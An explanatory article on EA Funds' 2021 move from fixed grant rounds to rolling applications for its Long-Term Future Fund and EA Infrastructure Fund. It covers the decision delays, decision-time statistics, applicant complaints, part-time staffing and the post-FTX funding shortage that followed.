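# EA Funds' 2021 move to rolling applications and its slow grant decisions

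## The June 2021 switch from fixed rounds to rolling applications

EA Funds pools donations into several funds and pays them out as grants. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, where money and effort do the most good. According to *EA Funds organisational update: Open Philanthropy matching*, it started in 2017 and in 2020 separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, though the two kept a common legal parent. Its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran from 2017 to 2026, paid for work to reduce catastrophic risks, in practice mostly risks from AI. Its EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for projects that support the effective altruism community. Two other funds cover animal welfare and global health.

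Until June 2021, the LTFF and the EAIF worked in grant rounds, each with one deadline and one decision date. They then moved to rolling applications, so anyone could apply on any day, and the managers aimed to decide most cases within 21 days. By 2023, applicants and the LTFF's chair were describing late and unreliable decisions. The LTFF later went back to rounds as a trial, which it announced in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*.

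### Who ran the funds and who relied on them

Jonas Vollmer was executive director of EA Funds in 2021 and acting chair of the EAIF until Max Daniel took over in July. Fund managers, most of them part-time, evaluated applications. A fund's chair assigned the applications, tracked deadlines and reviewed the other managers' evaluations. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Vollmer and Deere, March 2021) named Asya Bergal as chair of the LTFF, alongside Oliver Habryka, who led the discussion site LessWrong, and Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts and had just accepted a second job, at Open Philanthropy, a far larger grantmaker.

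The teams were already short of time. The November 2020 round drew a record number of applications, and the March 2021 round drew even more. Vollmer and Deere wrote that the workload was more than the regular managers could support, even after the new appointments. They planned to hire more and meanwhile brought in guest managers for a round or so at a time. Ozzie Gooen was one of the LTFF's guest managers that spring.

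Someone who wanted a few months' salary to try out AI safety research had few places to apply besides the LTFF. In *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!* (2020), a public question session that the fund's managers held in December 2020, Habryka said that without the fund there would be "a pretty big hole" in the money available to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors disliked giving to individuals and young organisations, which often lacked charity status, so donors got no tax deduction. CEA had set up legal arrangements to get round that problem. Gleave added that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 percent a year while still mentoring new staff properly. That left talented people without a post, and Gleave saw the LTFF's grants to individuals partly as a way to support them while the organisations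 grew.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021) lists 27 grants totaling $1,650,795, each below the figure Habryka gave as Open Philanthropy's usual minimum. Fifteen were under $50,000. David Reber got $3,273 to research extensions of a cautious type of learning agent, Daniel Filan got $5,280 for technical support on a podcast about AI risk, and John Wentworth got $35,000 for independent research that four of the six managers gave the highest possible score.

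Even so, Gleave wrote in the same report of applying "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research, because it is hard to be productive in isolation. When a forum commenter took this as general scepticism, Habryka objected that hardly any other funder had supported as many independent researchers.

### How the rounds worked

In February 2021 EA Funds published its deadlines through the end of 2022. Every decision date was 26 days after the deadline, but an applicant who missed a deadline by a day had to wait for the whole of the next cycle. The last column below shows that wait, calculated from the published dates.

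| Deadline | Decision by | Longest wait, if the applicant had just missed the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2021 | 2 April 2021 | – |
| 13 June 2021 | 9 July 2021 | 123 days |
| 3 October 2021 | 29 October 2021 | 137 days |
| 6 February 2022 | 4 March 2022 | 151 days |
| 5 June 2022 | 1 July 2022 | 144 days |
| 2 October 2022 | 28 October 2022 | 144 days |

Under the schedule, a person who applied on 8 March 2021 was due an answer by 9 July, 123 days later. Under the targets that Vollmer announced in June, the same application would have been due an answer within 42 days at most, and most likely within 21. If applications had arrived evenly between March 2021 and February 2022, the average wait under the schedule would have been about 82 days. Real applications surely bunched up before the deadlines, which lowers the average, but some of those applicants had already been waiting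 to apply with a finished plan, and decision times don't include that wait.

The managers proposed to save applicants time mainly by starting on each application when it came in, not by evaluating it much more quickly. Under the old system, someone who applied right at the deadline waited at most 26 days, so the 21-day target was only slightly faster and the 42-day limit was slower.

The old system was also less rigid than it looks in the table. According to the February call, the LTFF and the EAIF could evaluate urgent applications faster if the applicant asked on the form. In March 2021 Vollmer explained that the funds used rounds because "it saves us some effort per application", but said that a project needing money within a month could still get it when the next decision date was three months away. Vollmer also said that a project that would have a very large impact if funded within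 three days, and none otherwise, had a high chance of getting the money. The LTFF did make off-cycle grants, and its May 2021 report has a section for them that includes $6,917 for a research assistant on a project about the lessons of COVID-19.

So the 123 days applied to people who had no urgent case or didn't know they could make one. The second group may have been large. In the December 2020 session, someone answering for the fund said applicants often assumed the deadlines were fixed when the managers could work around them. An exception that people have to know about and argue for tends to favour the well connected, and letting everyone apply at any time removes at least that problem.

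### The announcement of 17 June 2021

The EAIF's managers had mentioned a little earlier that they would move to rolling applications after one more round with a deadline of 13 June. Four days after that deadline, Jonas Vollmer (2021) officially announced the change for both funds in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*.

The managers would aim to evaluate most applications within 21 days of submission and all of them within 42. Applicants could mark a request as time-sensitive and might then get an answer within a few days. Vollmer set no penalty or fallback for missing these targets. The wording on the funds' website was soon a little firmer. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* quotes a passage stating that a fund "will respond with a funding decision within six weeks", and typically in three.

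Vollmer also opened a second form, on which anybody could suggest a person to fund or an idea for spending the money. The managers would read every suggestion but expected to follow up on only a few. Grants could range from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. They could fund student scholarships, career exploration, local groups or academics who wanted to buy themselves out of teaching. Applicants could ask for a grant without public reporting.

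The Animal Welfare Fund stayed on fixed rounds, and Vollmer did not say why. One plausible reason is that it had a different kind of applicant. A questioner in the December 2020 session noted that the fund's latest round went entirely to organisations, while all but one of the LTFF's grants went to individuals. An organisation with some reserves can plan around a deadline more easily than a person between jobs.

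One reader asked whether "anytime" included applying a year ahead. Vollmer first answered that the managers would typically prefer to wait 6 to 12 months and see how the project developed. Daniel was more open to early commitments, particularly in academia, where other funders want applications long in advance. Evan Hubinger, newly appointed to the LTFF, had no objection to funding a project 6 to 12 months early.

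Approved applicants still had to wait for payment. Asked about this the next day, Vollmer estimated that due diligence would take a week and the transfer up to 31 days more, because EA Funds paid grants in monthly batches. That made 1 to 6 weeks from decision to payment, typically 3.5. If the estimates for decision and payment both held, a typical applicant would have the money about six and a half weeks after applying, and the slowest would wait twelve. Vollmer thought this was tolerable because most grantees cared more about getting a definite decision than about when the money arrived. He said an urgent payment could go through in a few days if the grantee returned the paperwork promptly.

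### The reasons for the switch

The announcement contains almost no argument for the change. A reader, Josh Jacobson, gave the first one 43 minutes after Vollmer posted the announcement. Jacobson knew of people who would have applied for a grant but found no round open, so they moved on to something they considered less valuable. Sometimes the obstacle was the decision date. Vollmer replied that the team hoped the change would help such people.

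This evidence is thin, though the problem it describes is believable. Jacobson didn't name anyone or give any numbers, and disclosed having received LTFF money (the May 2021 report records a grant of $26,500). Vollmer's reply shows that the managers welcomed the argument, but not that they had acted on it.

Gleave's write-ups from that spring include better-documented cases of the same problem, although the deadlines were other funders'. Amon Elders wanted to start a PhD in Britain with a focus on AI safety. Little funding was available there for students from abroad, and its deadlines were earlier in the year, so waiting for the next ones would have delayed the PhD by a year. The LTFF granted Elders $250,000. David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety group at Cambridge, had received the faculty offer after many funding deadlines had passed, so the group's prospective students were shut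 out of most scholarships for that year. The LTFF made both grants in an ordinary round. They show how a missed deadline can set a researcher back, and also that a fund with three rounds a year could sometimes help people who had missed other funders' deadlines. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund: May 2021 grant recommendations*, a fund manager called the LTFF one of the few funders able to make grants at short notice.

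Bergal gave the fullest account of the motive in 2023, when she stepped down as chair. She called rolling applications the biggest change she had pushed for in the role, and believed the idea was originally Gooen's. Gooen had been a guest manager in the LTFF's March–April 2021 round, so the suggestion may well have come from that experience, but the attribution relies on Bergal's memory.

Bergal argued that because other grantmakers either had fixed deadlines or funded a narrower range of things, a fund that would consider anything at any time would see applications that nobody else saw. A grant to a project with no other possible funder changes more than a grant to one that would have found the money elsewhere. She guessed that this had given the fund's impact "a pretty big boost", but she had championed the change and gave no count of grants that a fixed round would have missed. In the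 same post, she said that the switch had also made it harder for part-time managers to keep up with their deadlines.

That burden was foreseeable in 2021, given Vollmer's remark about effort per application and the record number of applicants. Neither the announcement nor Vollmer's replies beneath it explain how the managers meant to handle it, beyond the appointment of Hubinger and the guest managers.

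### The missing payout reports

The rounds had also set the timing of the funds' payout reports, though nobody mentioned this in June. Each round ended with a report in which the fund told donors what it had funded and why, so without rounds there was no natural date for one. On 13 December 2021 a forum user, vipulnaik, pointed out that the LTFF's page showed nothing after 1 April. Vollmer answered that the funds would still publish about three reports a year, that several were late, and that some should appear within days or weeks.

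Another user then tried to work out from the accounts whether the LTFF had made any grants at all. Its page showed a balance of about $2.5 million at the end of November. This was exactly what the fund had raised since the end of April, the month of its last report ($3.6 million in 2021 so far, minus $1.1 million by the end of April), so it appeared to have spent nothing for seven months. Vollmer said that this was wrong, and that the funds had made dozens of grants since the last reports, far more by number and by value than in the same period of 2020. The payout total on each fund's page counted only grants that had appeared in a report, while the balance, Vollmer said, accounted for unreported grants too. Vollmer conceded that this was confusing and expected to make the balance less prominent. The website was also still advertising the old schedule of February, July and November grants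 half a year after the switch, and Vollmer corrected it that week.

The LTFF's next report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *July 2021*, came out after this exchange had begun and described itself as "substantially delayed". It covers 18 grants worth $982,469. Several had timing that suited a rolling system: $1,571 for a two-week summer school, $11,094 towards four extra students on a summer research programme, and six months' salary for a writer waiting for another funder's grant to come through. Some of these applications may have predated the switch, since the report runs up to July and doesn't date each application. *July 2021* also notes that public reports were now optional for grantees. Bergal later stopped requiring the detailed reports from the fund's managers too, and replaced them with a database of grants, because she felt the managers had more applications than they could handle.

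## How long decisions took and what applicants reported

EA Funds didn't publish its decision times regularly. The available figures come from payout reports, Bergal's 2023 post on stepping down as chair, and forum comments. Each source covers a different set of applications. Decision times don't include the wait for payment.

### What EA Funds promised and what it reported

EA Funds initially promised on its website to decide on applications within six weeks, and typically within three. By September 2023, it had changed this to within eight weeks, and typically within four.

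The LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a median decision time of 29 days. Bergal repeated that median in her farewell post and added a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history, which she called "very unstable". She wrote that the fund had taken a very long time over a few applications and could not reliably answer urgent ones in time.

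The gap between the median of 29 days and the mean of 54 points to some very long waits, even though the mean goes back to the fund's early years and so covers a somewhat different set of applications. If both figures described the same applications, the slower half would have averaged at least 79 days, because the faster half can't have averaged more than 29.

Linchuan Zhang (Linch), Caleb Parikh (calebp) and colleagues took public questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Parikh led EA Funds, and Zhang was a fund manager who had recently begun working on the fund almost full-time. Asked about delays, Zhang answered on 6 September 2023 that the median was about a month and the average about two months, "last time we checked", and called this "obviously very bad". These may be Bergal's figures, rounded.

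Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *March 2024* (2024) reports that the EAIF's decisions took a median of 27 days and a mean of 42 between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024. The LTFF's report for roughly the same months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024), counts 825 applications and gives no decision times, although the period includes autumn 2023, when people were openly criticising the fund for its delays.

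Parikh gave the most favourable figures in the comments on Igor Ivanov's March 2024 complaint, *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*. For applications from the previous 90 days across all the funds, Parikh reported a median decision time of 20 days and a mean of 25.

| Applications covered | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 | not given | Bergal and colleagues |
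| LTFF, whole history up to 2023 | not given | 54 | Bergal |
| LTFF, period not stated | about 30 | about 60 | Zhang, September 2023 |
| EAIF, June 2023 to March 2024 | 27 | 42 | Zhang and colleagues |
| EAIF, same period, paid grants only | 57 | 61 | Zhang and colleagues |
| All funds, the 90 days before the comment | 20 | 25 | Parikh, March 2024 |

Bergal at first warned people with urgent requests that the LTFF "may or may not" manage to answer in time. In 2023 she decided this warning was too weak, and the fund then used the form to tell them that it was short of capacity and that they should apply to other funders as well. The eight-week promise was still on the site that September. Zhang had thought it was gone, and apologised when a commenter pointed it out.

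By the following March, the site no longer contained any commitments, only predictions and aspirations, according to a reply from EA Funds' side in the comments on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*. The form said that the funds aimed to answer everyone in two months and most people in three weeks, but currently couldn't. Other parts of the site still gave 21 days as the usual time. An undated version of the front page, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, is also inconsistent, with a notice asking applicants to allow extra time and a line further down still advertising grants as "quick & easy to apply for". *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* gave a date rather than an estimate for the trial round that the LTFF opened in December 2024, saying that everyone who applied by 15 February would hear by 31 March, 44 days after the deadline.

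### What the averages leave out

A fund can reject a hopeless application in a few minutes, and these desk rejections bring the average down. Of the 266 applications in the EAIF's report, 93 were desk rejections. The median over the whole period was 27 days, but it was 57 days for the grants that the fund paid out. An applicant with a good project who relied on the overall median would have planned for about half the real wait. Some of the difference may be paperwork, since the report gives a "turnaround" for paid grants without specifying whether it ends at the decision or at the payment.

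The LTFF published no such split. Bergal and colleagues give its acceptance rate as 50 percent without desk rejections and 37.4 percent with them, which implies that about a quarter of its applications were desk rejections. If the 29-day median includes them, the median for applications that got a proper evaluation was probably longer.

Recent applications cause a different problem, because many of them are still open. Suppose ten people apply on the same day. The fund decides six cases after 10 days and will take 90 days over the other four. After 30 days somebody works out the average and counts the four open cases as if they had closed that day:

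(6 × 10 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 18 days

Once all ten cases have closed, the mean is

(6 × 10 + 4 × 90) / 10 = 42 days

The median is 10 days both times, so it gives no sign of the four people who waited three months.

Parikh's figures had this weakness, at least in part. He warned that the 30-day figures were volatile because they included open applications. The mean was 14 days for applications from the last 30 days, 23 for the last 60 and 25 for the last 90, as one would expect if the shorter windows cut off long waits. Even a 90-day window cannot show a wait of more than 90 days. Ivanov, whose complaint had started the discussion, had applied about 140 days earlier and so was not in the figures.

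When commenters raised this, Parikh repeated the calculation separately for closed and open applications and found differences of 0 to 10 days. He considered these differences small, though 10 days would be large relative to a mean of 25 days.

The size of the LTFF's queue allows a rough check on Parikh's mean of 25 days. Parikh mentioned that the fund had over 100 applications in its pipeline, and it had received 825 in eleven months, or about 2.5 a day. If the queue was neither growing nor shrinking, the average application must have spent at least 40 days in it, which is closer to the EAIF's 42 days than to Parikh's 25. However, a recent rush of applications would also lengthen the queue, some of the 100 may have been approved cases waiting for paperwork, and Parikh's mean covered the other funds too.

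Withdrawals probably matter less. One commenter argued that a person who gives up waiting never gets a decision, so counting the withdrawal date as the decision date makes the fund look faster. Parikh replied that applicants very rarely withdrew and that excluding withdrawals would change the average by less than a day. He also guessed that slowness caused at most 5 percent of withdrawals, but EA Funds didn't record the reasons. Applicants who stop answering emails or quietly take another job may never show up as withdrawals.

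Parikh also gave results from an anonymous feedback form. Applicants rated the process 4.67 out of 5 overall, the processing time 4.58, the evaluation time 4.3 and communication with evaluators 4.7. These scores are hard to reconcile with the surrounding comments. When somebody asked what share of applicants had filled in the form, Parikh didn't have the number, so the scores could reflect nearly all applicants or mostly those who had just received money. Parikh doubted that the statistics fully described applicants' experience, and wrote that a few very slow cases made the general experience much worse.

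One commenter suggested that it would have helped to have figures only for applications at least three months old, showing the share still without an answer and the wait at the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles. Applicants could then see how long the slower decisions took. Parikh said the approach seemed reasonable and made a note to put some statistics on the site, but did not commit to it because keeping them up to date could take a lot of work. Another reader asked how many decisions had met the timeline on the website. The reply was that this was hard to answer because the timeline had changed a few times.

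Esben Kran had asked for much the same thing six months earlier, in the session with Linch and colleagues. Kran wanted the distribution, its change over time, and separate figures for accepted applications. No answer appears under the question.

### AI Safety Support runs out of money

AI Safety Support helped people enter AI safety research, especially those who knew nobody in the field. It ran a newsletter and a Slack workspace, offered free health coaching, and handled money for projects that had no legal entity. Both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder in the area, had supported it before.

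AI Safety Support applied to the LTFF and ran out of money while waiting for the decision. In 2023 JJ Hepburn, who ran it, announced an indefinite pause. Hepburn wrote that lack of funding was one factor among others, and in the comments also named burnout.

A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had talked to a donor who could have funded the organisation for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF hadn't decided yet. Assuming that the fund had plenty of money, the donor took the delay to mean that its managers had found a problem with the project. A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was low on money and had been holding the application for that reason. Hepburn believed that the fund would have rejected the application long before if it had fallen below the normal funding bar, and that telling the donor this could have helped both AI Safety Support and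 the LTFF. But by then Hepburn no longer wanted to run the project, even with full funding.

This is one person's account, without the donor's name or the length of the wait, and Hepburn was guessing that the application was above the normal bar. But the main point fits what the fund published. Bergal and colleagues reported in the summer of 2023 that they had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of grants above the bar, and Zhang described the same practice in September. The managers could have told those applicants that they were on hold, even without deciding any sooner.

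Hepburn later made the general claim in *Uncommon career advice* that certainty is more important than speed. Hepburn argued that an applicant who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it after 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it after 85. The second applicant can plan, while the first has to work out when it is acceptable to send a reminder and worries about annoying the person who will decide whether they keep their job. Published averages don't help with this, and Hepburn compared relying on them to using a taxi app that shows last year's average waiting time and no map. If the median is 30 days and it is now day 35, the application isn't late, and the answer might come tomorrow or in another month.

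I find no way round the exception Hepburn also allowed, which is that plenty of people need money quickly.

A student whose term is about to start gains little from an answer that reliably arrives in 90 days. But the claim is convincing for an organisation with a few months of reserves, as AI Safety Support illustrates.

### The complaint about the EA Infrastructure Fund

Ivanov is a psychotherapist who works mainly with people in effective altruism and wanted to treat some of them for free. On 20 October 2023 Ivanov applied to the EAIF with a hard deadline of 24 November. An automatic reply said to expect a decision before then, but none came. On 5 December Parikh apologised and wrote that an update would follow "within the next few days". On 18 December he expected to decide that week. On 30 January he wrote that the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, if the lawyers agreed.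 Ivanov took this as a yes, stopped accepting new clients and made promises to other people. In late February the lawyers were still looking at it, and by 8 March another date had passed. Ivanov counted 35 emails to three fund managers.

Parikh apologised for the communication but disputed parts of the account. He said he had mostly given aims, not promises, and that the January email had rejected the original application and opened a discussion about another one. Grants for mental health support were legally difficult because the fund had to show a public benefit. He later added that a plain rejection would have been better, even if it had lowered Ivanov's chance of getting money. Tom Barnes, the fund manager responsible for the application, admitted that he hadn't reached even an initial decision until 20 November, four days before the deadline.

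Readers disagreed about who was at fault. One warned against acting on an expression of interest. Another agreed that Ivanov had made mistakes, but thought Parikh should have stopped giving such optimistic dates after missing several. The emails Ivanov quoted support that criticism whether the dates were promises or only predictions, because repeatedly missed dates are no use to an applicant in either case.

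Other applicants also complained. One had waited four months for the LTFF, got no replies to emails and knew a couple of people with similar problems. Another got an EAIF decision after just under three months and had been asked for information already in the application. A third, who had received a grant after long delays, thought the people involved were overworked and in a difficult legal situation, and objected mainly to the misleading timeframes on the form. Parikh replied that in some of the cases applicants had taken weeks to answer short questions or hadn't mentioned receiving money elsewhere.

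These accounts show that applicants to both funds waited several months and had emails go unanswered, but not how often this happened. The LTFF alone evaluated over 1,000 applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and people with a grievance are more likely to join a thread with "lies" in its title. Applicants also have a reason to keep quiet, since they may need the same funder next year. After the pause, Hepburn heard from several people with bad experiences, at least one of whom had drafted a post but didn't feel comfortable publishing it. Some had received LTFF money before but never reapplied, and left their projects or the field, so they wouldn't appear in any figures on decision times.

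### Whether other funders were faster

Ryan Carey, a forum commenter, made the harshest criticism in the September 2023 session. Carey wrote that the two-month average presumably included many easy decisions, so hard ones took longer. Carey also said that the fund warned applicants it might miss their deadlines but not that it might miss its own, and that applicants could still be emailing weeks after the fund's deadline to find out what was going on. If the fund couldn't "get it together on a basic level", Carey wrote, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

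Zhang called this "very fair" and pointed donors to Manifund, a newer funder he thought was faster. Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the SFF and Longview, another grantmaker, and didn't see how Carey could know the LTFF was slower than average. The fund had recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants in 16 months, mostly with part-time staff. He agreed that it should give applicants more accurate expectations, but doubted that doing so would have raised its impact by more than 10 percent.

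One commenter, an experienced nonprofit fundraiser named abrahamrowe, supported Parikh. He guessed that foundations usually take three to six months to answer, that an answer in two months was faster than 80 percent of them, and that one in a month was faster than 95 percent. He also thought EA Funds was the fastest on average of the funders Parikh had listed. These are one fundraiser's impressions, and foundations that give to established charities are a poor comparison for a fund that pays individuals' living costs, such as rent.

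The few other data points are mixed. Manifund's application to the SFF took about five months one year, compared with two or three in earlier years. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought three months was defensible for projects above $500,000 and expected to decide faster on small ones. Habryka wrote in the comments on *Uncommon career advice* that Lightspeed Grants, run by his organisation Lightcone, told every applicant within two weeks whether they would get an early grant. Hepburn remembered Lightspeed's main decisions as late but praised how it had kept applicants informed.

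Carey replied to Parikh that the LTFF was missing a standard it had set itself, whatever other funders did. Habryka thought this was unfair given how fast applications had grown, and Carey partly conceded. Another commenter, Rebecca, disagreed with Habryka, arguing that a temporary surge lasts a couple of months and this one had gone on for at least eight. Zhang later said that he and Parikh had disagreed because they understood "basic level" differently. Parikh was comparing the fund with its peers, while Zhang was thinking of how the work felt from the inside, where he often didn't have it together.

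## Why decisions slowed

### The path of one application

Parikh listed the stages of an application in the comments on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*. If a researcher asked the LTFF for six months' salary, for example, the chair first had to assign the application to a fund manager, who would then read it, ask the researcher questions and check references. This could easily take weeks, because a manager who worked five hours a week for the fund had other applications to assess and had to wait for replies.

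Next the other managers voted, the chair reviewed the evaluation, and outside advisers looked at the application. The chair then told the researcher the result, which still depended on a legal check. The chair had to act at three points, and one busy person could hold up an application that everyone else had finished with.

The vote probably mattered little at the LTFF in 2023. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) wrote that, for most applications, only one manager looked at them before she did. Habryka described the same practice that September and said the managers had hardly any time to discuss grants. This saved the managers work but left the chair as the only check on most decisions.

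Ivanov's application to the EAIF stalled at both the first evaluation and the legal check. Parikh wrote that most long delays had unrelated causes, such as a complicated legal issue or a bug in the application tracker, and that EA Funds already had procedures for finding stuck cases. Such problems may explain the worst waits, but a more general cause is needed to explain a queue of over 100 applications.

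### More applications, and fewer easy ones

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, by Bergal's count, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Applications roughly quadrupled, and the number of grants rose almost eightfold. Since grants usually take more work than rejections, the workload probably grew faster than the number of applications.

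The LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 gives monthly averages from the second half of 2021 onwards. The other rows below are calculated from totals.

| Period | LTFF applications per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 211 in the year |
| March 2021 round | 32 | 129 in the round, assuming three such rounds a year |
| July to December 2021 | 35 | reported average |
| 2022 | 69 | reported average |
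| Early 2023 | 90 | reported average |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | 825 in eleven months |

Easy rejections also became rarer. *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (Bergal 2021) reports 33 desk rejections among the 129 applications in the March 2021 round, or 26 percent. Three years later, Parikh wrote that fewer than 10 percent of the LTFF's applications in the previous 30 days were obvious rejections. Parikh may have used a narrower definition, but if the figures are comparable, the managers had many more applications and had to evaluate a larger share of them.

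Some of the demand came from projects the fund itself had supported. In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. By August 2023 many of its participants were applying to the LTFF for money to continue their research. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) quotes Habryka, who called these applications highly time-sensitive and better than usual. People who finish a programme together tend to need money at about the same time, so applications could still bunch up without a common deadline.

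### Part-time managers and one chair

Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal suspected the hours were falling. The fund asked for at least five, but people worked less. EA Funds paid $60 an hour, though many managers volunteered. Parikh was the only full-time employee across all the funds.

Habryka estimated in September 2023 that the LTFF ran on about 1.5 full-time equivalents. If full-time means 40 hours a week, that is 60 hours a week for about 17 new applications, or about three and a half hours per application. That time had to cover reading, questions, references and the chair's review.

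Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community building made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. The LTFF made about 250, so by these guesses it made around three times as many grants per person. That ratio overstates the LTFF's relative efficiency, though. Zhang thought Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants were 10 to 20 times larger in dollars, and a large grant to an organisation usually needs more scrutiny than one that covers a few months' salary.

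The LTFF's team grew by half, from three regular managers and three guests in spring 2021, according to its May 2021 report, to four permanent managers and five guests by mid-2023, while monthly applications nearly tripled. Turnover was also high. Matt Wage and Helen Toner left during Bergal's time on the fund, and Gleave, Hubinger and Becca Kagan joined as permanent managers and then left. Most wanted to prioritize their other work.

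This turnover took up the chair's time. Bergal wrote that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been on the fund. By that rule, an application handled by a manager with six months' experience took four times as much of her time as one handled by a manager with two years'. Hiring people she thought weaker added to her work, because she sometimes couldn't tell whether to trust a manager's summary of an application and felt she had to read the full application herself.

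Kagan, commenting under Bergal's post, nevertheless wanted EA Funds to hire managers with more time and less expertise. In Kagan's experience, the existing managers had very little time and little training or guidance. Another commenter, Joel Becker, asked whether putting less weight on expertise would make hiring easier. Bergal replied that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject very good grants or missed a consideration that made a grant bad, though she accepted that some other arrangement might work better overall. Becker then suggested letting junior managers approve grants on their own when the risk of harm was low. Kagan also wanted a full-time chair, which would have addressed much of Bergal's objection, since her main concern was her own lack of time.

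Grantmakers were hard to recruit, particularly ones who knew technical AI safety. Bergal admitted that she was partly responsible, because she doubted that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking and so wasn't good at persuading them. She was also unsure whether her own work for the LTFF was more valuable than her work at Open Philanthropy, and Zhang attributed some of the fund's problems to this uncertainty.

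The EAIF was even more short-staffed. Barnes wrote in March 2024 that it had gone from five part-time managers in summer 2023 to three, and then late that year to just Barnes, with Parikh as acting chair. Barnes doubted that the fund's staff time over the previous three months had averaged more than a quarter of a full-time position.

### Hundreds of separate deadlines

Bergal thought the part-time arrangement worked less well with rolling applications. Under the old system, a manager could plan for three busy stretches a year and do much less in between. After the switch, every application had its own deadline, and at 878 applications a year, about 17 arrived each week. Managers had to work steady hours to keep up, but they had taken the role on the understanding that their main jobs came first. A manager who spent three weeks on a deadline at work could return to several applications already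 past the 21-day target.

Nobody had the authority to insist that people work certain hours. Bergal wrote that without a formal managerial relationship, it was hard to count on people, including herself, to work reliable hours or keep track of deadlines.

In the September 2023 session with Linch Zhang and colleagues, the commenter Rebecca suggested automatic deadline notifications. Zhang answered that the fund already had them. He thought that ignoring one deadline made it much easier to ignore the next, both for an individual and in a team's culture. He planned to clear the backlog first and then make people responsible for each other's deadlines. He called this one of the fund's top four priorities, though not the highest.

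If Zhang was right, individual deadlines are easy to miss repeatedly. Perhaps only the applicant and one manager notice when a decision is late, and the manager can let it happen again the following week. Rounds mostly avoid this problem because every applicant and every manager knows when the fund misses the date for a whole round.

### How a backlog keeps decisions slow

The effect of a backlog follows from Little's law, a result in queueing theory:

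number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

With about 2.5 applications arriving a day, a pipeline of over 100 implied an average wait of at least 40 days. To keep the average wait to 21 days at that rate, the fund could have had only about 50 applications open at once.

A small shortfall in decisions can create a long queue. Suppose 2.5 applications arrive each day and the managers decide 2.3. After a year, 73 more applications are waiting, which adds about a month to the wait. If the managers then speed up to 2.5 a day, the queue stays the same length. To clear those 73 applications within three months, they would have to decide about 3.3 a day, a third more than arrive. A few bad months can therefore slow decisions long after the original cause has gone.

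### The collapse of FTX and the shortage of money

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been among the largest donors to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. Bergal wrote that the fund had been especially unreliable since then. More people applied, and because there was less money overall, each decision was harder and had higher stakes. Work on the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. Kagan, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the legal parent of EA Funds, left the LTFF for lack of time and later chose not to return, having become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision.

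At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its funding bar. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, thought the higher bar slowed decisions because the borderline projects were now better, so managers deliberated longer over each one.

By 3 July 2023 the fund was running out of money. It had $992,870 in reserves and had been spending about $1 million a month. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, but was replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer to match donations, according to EA Funds' organisational update. The fund therefore put applications that fell between its old and new bars on hold. Zhang wrote that waiting for donations and trying to refer these applications to other funders both took time, and that he was putting fundraising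 and public communication ahead of answering applicants quickly.

AI Safety Support was one of the applicants on hold. Another person commented on the payout report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and received no reply. Someone from the fund apologised and said that an email explaining the situation should have just arrived. In cases like this, the decision time depended on how much money the fund had as well as how quickly its managers worked.

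The funding shortage soon eased. Zhang and Parikh reported that by 13 September donations and matching had brought in about $3.3 million, and that Zhang no longer considered the LTFF very short of money for the next six months. The fund could still spend only about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. Six months later, over 100 applications were still in the pipeline, so that summer's shortage can't account for all of the delay.

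### How much the switch explains

Applications had started to rise before June 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's report on its November 2020 round (2020) recorded three times as many applications as in the round before, and twice as many good ones. The managers' best guess was that this came from better outreach, particularly through the job board and newsletter of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Vollmer also mentioned heavier promotion when the March 2021 round drew 129 applications.

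The 2021 switch changed when the managers looked at applications. People could already submit the form on any day under the old system. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open* (2020) described the funds as having "rolling applications", with about four months between evaluations.

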